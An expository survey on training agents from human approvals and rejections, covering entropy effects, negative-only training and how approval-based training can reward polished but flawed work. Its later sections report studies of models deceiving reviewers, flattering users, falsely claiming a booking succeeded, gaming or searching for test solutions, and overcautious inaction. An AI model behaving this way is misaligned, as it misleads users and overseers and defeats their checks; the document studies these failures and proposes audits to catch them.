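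Recent work has again tried replacing the reviewer with software. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module that takes over when the robot has been stuck for some time and steers it back to a useful position. Its objective penalizes each human intervention. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, and it keeps learning alongside the robot. The Atari blocker stayed fixed while the agent searched for its weak points, so a module that keeps learning might correct such weaknesses sooner. UniIntervene++ still relies on a person to take over if the module fails.

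## What approvals and rejections do to exploration

Approving or rejecting an action decides whether it goes ahead, and also influences what the agent proposes next, because each training update changes the agent's action probabilities. Some updates concentrate the policy on a few actions, and others spread it across more. Once the policy is very concentrated, the agent has more or less stopped exploring.

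### One approval and one rejection

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and updates its preference scores as COACH does, with a step size of 1. Approving the first action (+1) changes the three scores by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Each new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by the exponential of the change:

0.50 × exp(0.5) = 0.824

0.30 × exp(−0.3) = 0.222

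0.20 × exp(−0.2) = 0.164

Dividing by their sum, 1.210, gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. A rejection (−1) reverses the signs of the changes and gives 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy is. With three actions it ranges from 0 bits, if the policy always takes the same one, to 1.58 bits, if it takes all three equally often. This policy starts at 1.49 bits.

| Action judged | After approval | Entropy | After rejection | Entropy |
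|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.50) | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.32, 0.43, 0.26 | 1.55 |
| Second (0.30) | 0.28, 0.56, 0.15 | 1.40 | 0.68, 0.12, 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Third (0.20) | 0.31, 0.23, 0.46 | 1.53 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.07 | 1.21 |

Approving the agent's most common action concentrates the policy, and rejecting that action spreads the policy out. The effects are reversed for the rarest action. A reviewer who approves usual actions and rejects unusual ones therefore narrows the policy with both approvals and rejections.

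Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived the exact condition for small steps. Each action gets a number

S = p(H + ln p)

where p is its probability and H is the policy's entropy, measured with natural logarithms. Approval lowers the entropy if the action's S is above the policy's average S, and raises it if S is below. Rejection does the opposite. In the example, H is 1.03, the three values of S are 0.168, −0.052 and −0.116, and their average, weighted by probability, is 0.045. Only the first action is above it.

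By this rule, approving the second action should spread the policy, but it does not in the table because a step of size 1 overshoots and makes that action the new favourite. With a step of 0.1, the entropy rises from 1.486 to 1.498 bits. Language-model training uses far smaller steps, so Wang and colleagues expect the rule to be accurate there. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) casts some doubt on this, since it reports that a related formula correlated only weakly with the entropy changes in real training runs. This may be because the theory assumes a simpler way of updating the weights than developers use.

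### What a baseline changes

Most training methods subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward before the update. This changes the individual updates but not their average direction. If a reviewer approves nine actions in ten, the average verdict is 0.8, so an approval counts as +0.2 and a rejection as −1.8. Approving the first action then raises its probability only from 0.50 to 0.54, while rejecting it lowers it to 0.20.

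Without a baseline, the numbers a developer assigns to the two buttons determine whether the agent learns from approvals, rejections or both. If a yes is 1 and a no is 0, the agent learns only from approvals, because rejections cause no update. If a yes is 0 and a no is −1, it learns only from rejections. A human score from 0 to 10 has a similar problem, because every score above 0 reinforces the action. The reviewer's 4 for rewriting the module would make rewriting more likely. Subtracting the average score of 4.75 turns the 4 into −0.75, a mild rejection.

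Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a low baseline can keep an agent from finding the best action. Their agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and began with a probability of about 0.6% for the best one. With a low baseline, some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the second-best action, but all 15 found the best with a higher baseline that made the updates equally noisy. Most rewards are above a low baseline, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happens to try first, while a high baseline makes it less likely to repeat its recent choices. The algorithm was natural policy gradient, which takes especially large steps after rare actions. Ordinary policy gradients are less prone to this problem.

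### Training on correct or incorrect answers alone

If rejections make an agent that is mostly wrong try a wider range of actions, it might learn from rejections alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7,500 mathematics problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and software checked the answers. The researchers trained one copy only on the correct attempts, making them more likely, and another only on the incorrect attempts, making them less likely. They then measured the share of new problems each copy solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives the results for two of their three tests, MATH and AIME 2025 (a set of 30 harder competition problems).

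| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

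Training only on incorrect attempts improved single-attempt accuracy almost as much as training on both correct and incorrect ones, and it did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Training only on correct attempts did reduce that number. With just four attempts at each MATH problem, the model trained this way already solved only 81.6% of them, compared with 83.7% for the original model. The differences on AIME with 256 attempts are less certain, because each problem is worth 3.3 points and the model trained only on correct attempts and the one trained only on incorrect attempts are just three problems apart.

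The three-action example shows how a rejection can improve a model even when nobody supplies a better answer. The rejected action loses probability, and the scores of the others rise in proportion to how likely they already were. This is enough if the model's second guess is usually right. Updates from rejections also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas approvals continue to reinforce a familiar answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rejections refine what a model already knows. They also report that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on incorrect attempts alone, but not when correct attempts were included at a tenth of their usual weight.

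Later tests support the view that rejections depend on existing knowledge. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on mathematics, which the model already knew well, and on logic puzzles, which it did not:

| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% |
| Incorrect attempts only | 68.7% | 1.5% |
| Correct attempts only | 70.3% | 24.8% |
| Both | 71.0% | 42.6% |

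On the puzzles, almost every attempt was wrong, and so were the alternatives that gained probability. A second model, from the Llama family, showed the same pattern.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared three models and found that training on both correct and incorrect attempts was best overall. One model got worse when trained on either kind alone. Another learned to guess answers without working them out when trained only on correct attempts, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on incorrect ones. The best setting they found gave correct attempts half the weight of incorrect ones. They also confirmed the reversal for rare actions. Entropy rose when they strengthened the reward for unlikely words in correct answers, and fell when they strengthened the penalty for unlikely words in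 incorrect answers.

Penalising every step of a failed attempt can also make correct solutions less likely, because wrong answers often begin with the same steps as right ones (*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, 2026).

The case for learning from rejections is strongest when they are more trustworthy than approvals. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to write programs and checked the programs using only the few tests printed beside each problem. A program that fails one of these tests is certainly wrong, but 21% of the programs that passed were also wrong on one set of problems, and 65% on another. Their method lowers the probability of failed programs and never reinforces those that passed. It multiplies each penalty by the share of attempts at that problem that passed,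 so there is no update if every attempt fails. An update in that case would push the model away from its failures with no evidence that it had a better alternative.

On the first set of problems, ordinary training with GRPO solved 37.2% in a single attempt, compared with 26.9% for the rejection-only method. The rejection-only method was ahead from eight attempts onwards, and with 512 attempts it solved 67.0%, compared with 48.5% for GRPO and 51.1% for the original model. Its advantage was least reliable on mathematics problems where the checker caught only about a tenth of the wrong answers, which left few rejections to learn from.

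### From answer checks to human verdicts

The labels in these experiments came from checking answers, not from people. Updates from human verdicts are computed the same way, since they depend only on the sign of the verdict and the probability of the action. The policy also still needs to contain good alternatives already.

Whether human rejections are more reliable than human approvals depends on the reviewer. Someone who clicks through permission prompts resembles the weak tests used by Xu and colleagues. If such reviewers seldom refuse a safe command, only their refusals are good evidence, and a developer could train on those alone. At a 97% approval rate, though, only 3% of the verdicts would be left to train on. Unlike a failed test, a refusal can also reflect the reviewer's taste, as it may for the rewrite in the failing-test example.

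Variety also matters less when the agent is in use. A programmer usually sees one suggestion, so success on the first attempt matters more than at least one success in 512 attempts. This also favours learning from approvals. Variety still matters during training, because neither approvals nor outcome rewards can reinforce an action that the agent never takes.

### Guidance when results are rare

Approvals help exploration most when the outcome reward comes only after a long series of correct actions. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with four possible actions at each step, only one of them correct. An agent that acts at random completes the task about once in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, episodes, and it learns nothing from the outcome reward until then. If a reviewer who knows the correct actions judges each attempt, and the agent can respond to a rejection by choosing an action it hasn't tried at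 that step, the agent needs an average of 2.5 tries per step, or 25 in total.

Real savings are smaller, but they can still be large. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) tested yes-or-no feedback from people on two Atari games in which the score arrives late. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins appear only after the next turn, and in Skiing, the game reports missed gates only at the end. A person watched slowed-down recordings and marked actions and situations as good, bad or "not sure". Training began with 500 judgments for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, and the person added more every 30 games. Ten neural networks learned to predict the judgments, and the agent received a small extra reward when it followed a prediction they largely agreed on.

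The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, compared with 70.5 for double DQN, a standard algorithm without human feedback, and about 154 for a human expert. In Skiing, the agent matched the expert. Leading algorithms had failed at both games even after more than 100 million frames. A version of TAMER that ignored the game score had already averaged about 180 in Bowling, so the outcome reward was not essential there. It mattered more in Skiing, where the agent did better than a policy that simply followed the predicted judgments.

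The comparison with 100 million frames does not show exactly how much effort was saved, because it leaves out the human's time. The comparison is clearer for the driving agent that learned from takeovers. It trained for one twenty-fifth as many steps as the agent with only a numeric reward, although its supervisor also showed it what to do.

In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) gave an agent advice on new levels of Frogger. The advice came from a model trained on descriptions of good moves, and the agent combined it with its own experience by multiplying probabilities, as Advise does. On a level where half the squares held obstacles and one move in five went wrong at random, only the advised agents learned a stable policy within 25,000 games. This held even when 40% of the descriptions followed a randomly chosen rule. However,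 programs wrote the descriptions, and those written by people would vary more.

### What the agent does not find out

This guidance is limited because a reviewer can judge only what the agent proposes. If the agent takes an excellent action once in 10,000 choices, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 verdicts will not include it. Rejecting other actions barely makes such a rare action more likely. In the three-action example, rejecting the first action raised the second from 0.30 to 0.43, but a fourth action with a probability of 0.0001 would have risen only to 0.000105. Chung and colleagues proved that an agent can escape this kind of trap if it samples every action often enough, however unlikely the action is under its current policy. That is practical with three actions but not with all the programs an agent could write. For programs, a demonstration or a suggestion from the reviewer is a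 better way to introduce something new.

A veto also prevents the agent from learning what the action would have done, so if the blocker wrongly stops a safe action, the agent's own data can't correct the mistake. For a coding agent, the developer can recover some of this information by running a sample of the vetoed changes on a disposable copy of the program, but there is no such copy for a car in traffic.

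Heavy penalties can teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose approval earns 1, rejection earns −1 and inaction earns 0. A new kind of repair that wins approval 30% of the time has an expected reward of −0.4, so training favours inaction. With practice the agent might have reached 80%, for an expected reward of +0.6, but it stops trying too soon. Composer's avoidance of risky edits and the Space Invaders agent that stayed on the left are examples of this. Tang and colleagues also found that too much weight on incorrect answers made a model overcautious and slowed its learning. This evidence is indirect, because a model that has to answer a mathematics problem cannot decline to act. If a rejection earns only −0.25 at first, the new repair has an expected reward of +0.125 and the agent keeps trying. The developer can keep the penalty this light as long as a veto prevents the damage.

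Reviewers may also reject a good action because they have never seen it before. This error is more likely when the reviewer has to judge before seeing any results. More verdicts from the same reviewer will not correct it.

### Choosing what to ask

The learner can select which actions the reviewer judges, rather than having the reviewer judge whatever the agent does. A predicted approval rate near 50% doesn't by itself make an action worth asking about, because the learner may have too little data to predict the verdict, or the reviewer may be inconsistent. A common way to tell these cases apart is to train several predictors and see whether they disagree. If one predicts a 90% chance of approval and another predicts 10%, a verdict should provide about 0.53 bits of information about which is right. If both predict 50%, the verdict will not distinguish between them.

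Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, went further and asked about behaviour that had never happened. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded movements how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to invent sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. A group of classifiers learns to predict the labels, each label has a fixed reward, and the process repeats until the predictions settle. Only then does an agent act on the learned reward. ReQueST looks for four kinds of sequence:

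- Sequences on which the classifiers disagree most, so that the answer is likely to change the predictions.
- Sequences with the highest predicted reward, which expose cases where the reward model is wrongly enthusiastic.
- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger without anyone entering it.
- Sequences unlike anything the user has labelled, whatever their predicted reward.

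In a simulated navigation task, the learned model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time, because their training data had not taught them to recognise any unsafe states. The users were simulated, and a person might find invented scenes harder to judge, so ReQueST balances how informative a sequence is against how realistic it looks. It also needs the initial recordings, which came from random movement. In a dangerous environment, moving randomly could lead the agent into the unsafe states the method is meant to avoid, so the researchers suggest using safe demonstrations instead.

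The same approach would work for the failing-test example. A developer could show the reviewer a description of an agent deleting the test and record the "no" before any agent has tried it. The developer could also describe the rewrite and attach the test results, so that the reviewer does not reject it merely because it is unfamiliar.

### Optimism, caution and fading

An agent also needs a rule for handling actions it has little evidence about. Suppose the reviewer has approved one action in 8 of 10 cases and another in 1 of 2, and the margin of uncertainty is 1/√n, where n is the number of verdicts on the action. An optimistic agent adds the margin to each approval rate, which gives 1.12 for the first action and 1.21 for the second, so it tries the second. A cautious agent subtracts the margin, which gives 0.48 and −0.21, so it stays with the first.

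Optimism makes sense when a mistake takes up only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, and caution makes sense when the action is irreversible. If the veto is reliable, a developer can combine the two by letting the agent propose actions optimistically while the blocker decides cautiously. The experiment by Chung and colleagues supports optimism, since the higher baseline set the expected reward above what the agent's current actions delivered. Caution is supported by the robots that chose actions by the low end of their estimated returns, which explored more safely. Xiao and colleagues got their best Bowling results by ignoring the least certain 3% of predictions about actions and the least certain 15% of predictions about situations, and the results were worse when they discarded many more or hardly any.

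The remaining remedy is to let human influence fade as outcome data accumulate. Arakawa and colleagues' agent chose the action with the highest weighted sum of estimated future outcome rewards and estimated human feedback. The weights began equal, but the human weight shrank by 0.01% at every step, halving about every 6,900 steps. When the simulated observer left after 30 episodes, this agent kept improving from outcome rewards, while one that learned only from feedback stagnated. Harrison and colleagues also reduced the weight of advice over time, so that the agent could abandon advice that turned out badly. Fading is not always necessary, since Xiao and colleagues kept the weight of human feedback constant and their Bowling agent still surpassed the human expert.

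Whether it is safe to fade out the reviewer's feedback depends on the outcome reward that replaces it. In the failing-test example, an agent that gradually stopped following the reviewer could learn to delete the test. Advice about how to do a task can fade once there are plenty of results, but the reviewer's prohibitions have to stay unless the outcome reward also enforces them.

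## When the agent learns what the reviewer will approve

A reviewer judges an agent's work by what they can see of it, such as the finished edit or the agent's own summary. Training on verdicts therefore raises

P(yes | what the reviewer sees)

averaged over everything the agent produces. The designer wants a higher share of good work. The two goals agree as long as the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Where the reviewer can't, an agent can win approval either by doing better work or by making bad work look better, and the verdicts reward both equally.

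A small difference in approval is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of a coding agent's sound work, and turns down the rest for clumsy style or unfamiliar methods. The reviewer approves 90% of work that is flawed but polished. At first, 5% of the agent's work is of this flawed kind. In each round, the developers retrain the agent to reproduce the mix of work that the reviewer approved. The ratio of flawed to sound work starts at 5 to 95, and each round multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125:

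| Rounds of retraining | Flawed share of work | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 81.5% |
| 25 | 50% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 95% | 89.5% |

After 25 rounds, half of the work is flawed, even though the reviewer never knowingly prefers flawed work. Anyone who looks only at the approval rate will think the agent is improving. If the reviewer approved 70% of flawed work instead of 90%, the flawed share would shrink to 1.4% after ten rounds. The reviewer would still miss most flaws, but the agent would improve because the reviewer would approve sound work more often than flawed work.

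Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this for training against a reward model. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training when the reward model predicts human judgments. Each reply gets a weight that rises exponentially with its reward, and a behaviour becomes more common if the replies that show it have a higher average weight than those that don't. The same formula describes the example, with the approval rate as the weight. If p is the flawed share, one round changes it by

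p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.8)/(overall approval rate)

This is 0.6 percentage points when p is 5% and 2.9 points when p is 50%. The drift is therefore slow at first, when it would be easiest to correct, and it can't begin if the agent never produces work that is polished but flawed.

### Reporting what it knows or predicting what people believe

A developer might try to get around the reviewer's blind spots by training the model to answer questions about its own work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is difficult. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly. In some of these videos, the diamond looks safe only because someone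 has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera.

To predict such a video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore want to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

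Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" takes the system's own picture of the situation and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, apply the distinction to a model that judges whether programs are correct:

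| Program | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "correct" | "correct" |
| Contains an obvious bug | "incorrect" | "incorrect" |
| Contains a bug too subtle for the reviewer | "incorrect" | "correct" |

If the training labels cover only the first two kinds of program, both reporters match every label, so training doesn't favour either one. Adding labels for the third kind makes training favour the human simulator, because the reviewer gets those labels wrong. If 20 of 1,000 labels contain this mistake, the human simulator matches all 1,000, while the direct translator matches only 980.

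Friedl and colleagues proved both points as theorems. If the reviewer's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the reviewer. Even if all the training feedback is correct, training may produce such a simulator if the reviewer would make mistakes in some other situation.

The second theorem shows that no number of correct yes-or-no labels can guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't estimate how likely a dishonest one is. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a real model might find it easier to translate what it already represents than to learn a separate theory of human error. The theorem also covers only methods that judge the agent by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the model's internal calculations.

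### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces this kind of problem, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The reviewers, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

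The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one against a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other against a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose two because reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this automatic reward and individual reviewers' judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between reviewers.

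Reviewers then judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
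| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't come from a change in which questions it answered correctly. Reviewers of the first trained model were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

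The reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten programmers made more errors. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the reviewer wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made faults harder to find by reading. In the reading task, the trained models invented statistics or quoted selectively from the passage, and they argued for wrong answers more consistently.

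The models were fairly small, with 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers worked under a time limit. With an hour per program, they would presumably have caught more errors. But people who review agents in real use also have limited time, and the experiment used standard training methods with no instruction to mislead anyone.

### Training on users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. The training used repeated rounds of KTO, which learns from single good or bad labels. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the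 trip. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave a thumbs up to replies that encouraged it. The original model almost never encouraged it, but the trained model did so within a few rounds.

The researchers then made just 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them. The other 98% rated responsible advice higher and kept getting it. A policy can respond differently to different people, so having reviewers who are good on average doesn't protect the minority whose approval rewards harm.

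Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Drawing three quarters of the training data from standard safety datasets improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had a second model discard conversations it judged harmful before each update. In the booking task this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter did not flag as harmful. The Road Runner agent had got past its blocker because of a similar gap in what a learned judge could detect.

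The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so these results don't measure how often real users would do so. They do show that an agent can learn bad behaviour from a small group of users, and OpenAI has since reported a case involving real users.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

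Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions. It is unclear from the account how much of the problem came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The account is stronger evidence about the testing. Users' approval was both part of the reward and a reason to release the model, so the early users' approval could not expose a fault in the reward.

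### Shoppers, flattery and mistaken beliefs

Later experiments measured the gap between approval and results more directly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant that knew each product's features, while the customer saw at most the price. The assistant was trained on simulated customers' judgments at the end of the conversation, before the customers found out whether the product was suitable. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell.

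The researchers then gave people the assistant and a shopping task, such as finding a television with 8K resolution. On average, participants rated the assistant 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating fell to 2.65, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64%. On the study's scale of value, an unsuitable purchase counts as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable product as 1. The average was −0.16, worse than buying nothing. A second assistant, trained on judgments that took simulated results into account, got almost the same initial rating, 3.69, even though its average value was much higher, at 0.43.

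A follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the assistant said about the feature the customer wanted. The share of conversations in which it claimed that the product had the feature was:

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

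Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. The model's claims drifted further from the truth than these estimates did, so the researchers concluded that it had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. This resembles the SmartVault problem, in which the information is present but the training rewards a different answer. However, the multiple-choice answers are also model outputs, so they are only an indirect measure of what the model represents.

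Training on approval can make a model more honest or less honest, depending on what the judge prefers in each case. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates made agreement with the error more common on these questions and less common on the others, where corrections scored higher.

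Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since that person often shares the mistake. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are a riskier signal than verdicts from independent reviewers, even when both groups are equally intelligent and careful. Experiments on users' reactions are consistent with this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a flattering model more, even though it could make their judgment worse. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant lower on respect than an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic ones.

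### Whether a number would help

A reviewer who scores work instead of approving or rejecting it still has the same blind spots. If sound work averages 8.0 out of 10 and polished, flawed work averages 8.5, training on scores will favour the flawed work. The participants who rated the shopping assistant 3.74 were already using a five-point scale.

A finer scale can help a little if reviewers know when they are unsure. Wen and colleagues asked their reviewers for one of five levels of confidence, from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. After the model's training, reviewers of the programs gave most of the additional wrong approvals at 75% confidence, so a developer could have discounted those. In the reading task, however, reviewers approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, and a finer scale would not have flagged those approvals as doubtful.

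An outcome reward doesn't rely on this judge. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled reviewers far less often. For programs, both rewards were automatic. The one that had produced misleading programs used two easy tests, while the measure of true correctness used all the available tests, an average of 34 per problem. So for programs, how thorough the check was mattered more than whether a person or a computer did it.

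Thorough checks can fail too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents hard repair tasks from real software projects, with no leaked solution to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, looking through the project's history, its internal storage and the rest of the file system. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in earlier training, where such searches had worked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The habit can also carry over to new tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model trained where it could game the tests later cheated in 14% of its apparently successful solutions to a separate set of programming problems.

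A trick that works on every problem is especially hard to train away. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested a checker that accepted the right answer to each problem and also a few wrong ones. The experiments kept the rate of false acceptance fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answers. The more widely the wrong answers were shared, the less training on other problems suppressed them, and when all problems shared them, the suppression disappeared. Human reviewers may have an equivalent weakness if a confident tone or a tidy layout wins their approval on every kind of task.

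### Whether approval is still the safer target

The argument for approval is that it limits how an agent can reach a result, which an outcome reward doesn't do. An agent that deletes the failing test or copies a stored solution still earns the full outcome reward. To earn approval, it has to behave in a way that looks acceptable to someone who can see what it did. This rules out openly destructive behaviour, including kinds that nobody thought to write into a reward formula. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly argues that when only the final answer to a science question is rewarded, guessing and then checking is always better than giving up, and a lucky search earns the same reward as a real derivation. It suggests penalising the process as well as the outcome, which a reviewer who reads the steps can do.

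Christiano and colleagues consider a more general version of this idea, which is to avoid building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. They agree that this would avoid the SmartVault's problem, but they worry that systems that do choose such plans may turn out to be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one despite the risk. This objection is about competition between developers and does not dispute the claim that approval is safer.

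Wen and colleagues raise a more direct objection. When an agent games an automatic measure, people can usually recognise that its work is bad and refuse to use it. If training has made the agent good at convincing people, the flaw gets past both the training signal and the person who was supposed to catch it. The developers may also miss it, because they check the agent's work by reading samples, as the reviewers did.

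Which signal is safer depends on whether the reviewer can follow the work. Human review is better at catching an agent that deletes a test, because anyone who sees the deletion can object. A complete set of tests is better for a long program that a reviewer has ten minutes to read. Many tasks contain both kinds of decision, which is a reason to require both approval and a good measured result, since the two checks have different weaknesses. Flawed work can still pass both, for example if an agent writes special code for the tested inputs and hides it in a function too complicated to read.

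### Checking the gap

The most direct check is to re-examine approved work after its results are known. A developer might review a random sample of approved edits a month later, using the bug reports. In the 25-round example, an audit of 200 approved pieces would find about 11 flawed ones at the start and 32 after ten rounds of retraining. Over those ten rounds, the approval rate would rise by only one point, which would look like a slight improvement.

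Audits can also correct the training data. A perfect audit of a random ninth of the approved work would be enough to stop the drift if the developers discarded the flawed pieces it found. The share of flawed work that enters the training data would fall from 90% to 80%, the same as for sound work.

That calculation assumes that the audit can recognise every kind of flaw. Suppose the developers audit all approved work, but their method catches only half of the kinds of flaw and always misses the others. The missed kinds start at 2.5% of the agent's work and make up half of it after about 31 rounds, only six rounds later than with no audit. Similarly, when the filter stopped the booking assistant from lying, the assistant began to discourage bookings. Auditors should therefore change their methods from time to time and keep looking for flaws they have not seen before.

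A random sample may also miss behaviour aimed at a few people. If a model treats 2% of its users badly, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations will include none of them. Williams and colleagues found that public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in their manipulative models. They recommend inspecting outputs from the situations used in training. Comparing the model's replies to the same request with different descriptions of the user would also help.

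A second check is to give some reviewers more time or better tools and compare their verdicts with the quick ones on the same work. In the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the right answers, and the programming task had its full set of tests. The most useful figure is the share of wrong outputs that quick reviewers approve, because overall agreement can stay high while this share rises. For coding agents, the extra tool can be a set of tests that the agent never sees. A program written only to pass the visible tests should fail the hidden ones, but *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that an agent can pass the hidden tests without solving the problem. Some agents also cheat and still fail the visible tests, so an audit limited to work that passes will miss them.

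A developer can test the reviewers by planting work with known flaws among work known to be sound and comparing the approval rates. In the example they would be 90% and 80%, so the developer could predict the drift before any retraining. Detecting a ten-point difference reliably takes about 200 pieces of each kind. The flawed pieces should look as good as the sound ones. *HARVE* (2026) uses this method to test reward models, with 1,203 pairs of answers that match in length, structure and tone but differ in one deliberate flaw.

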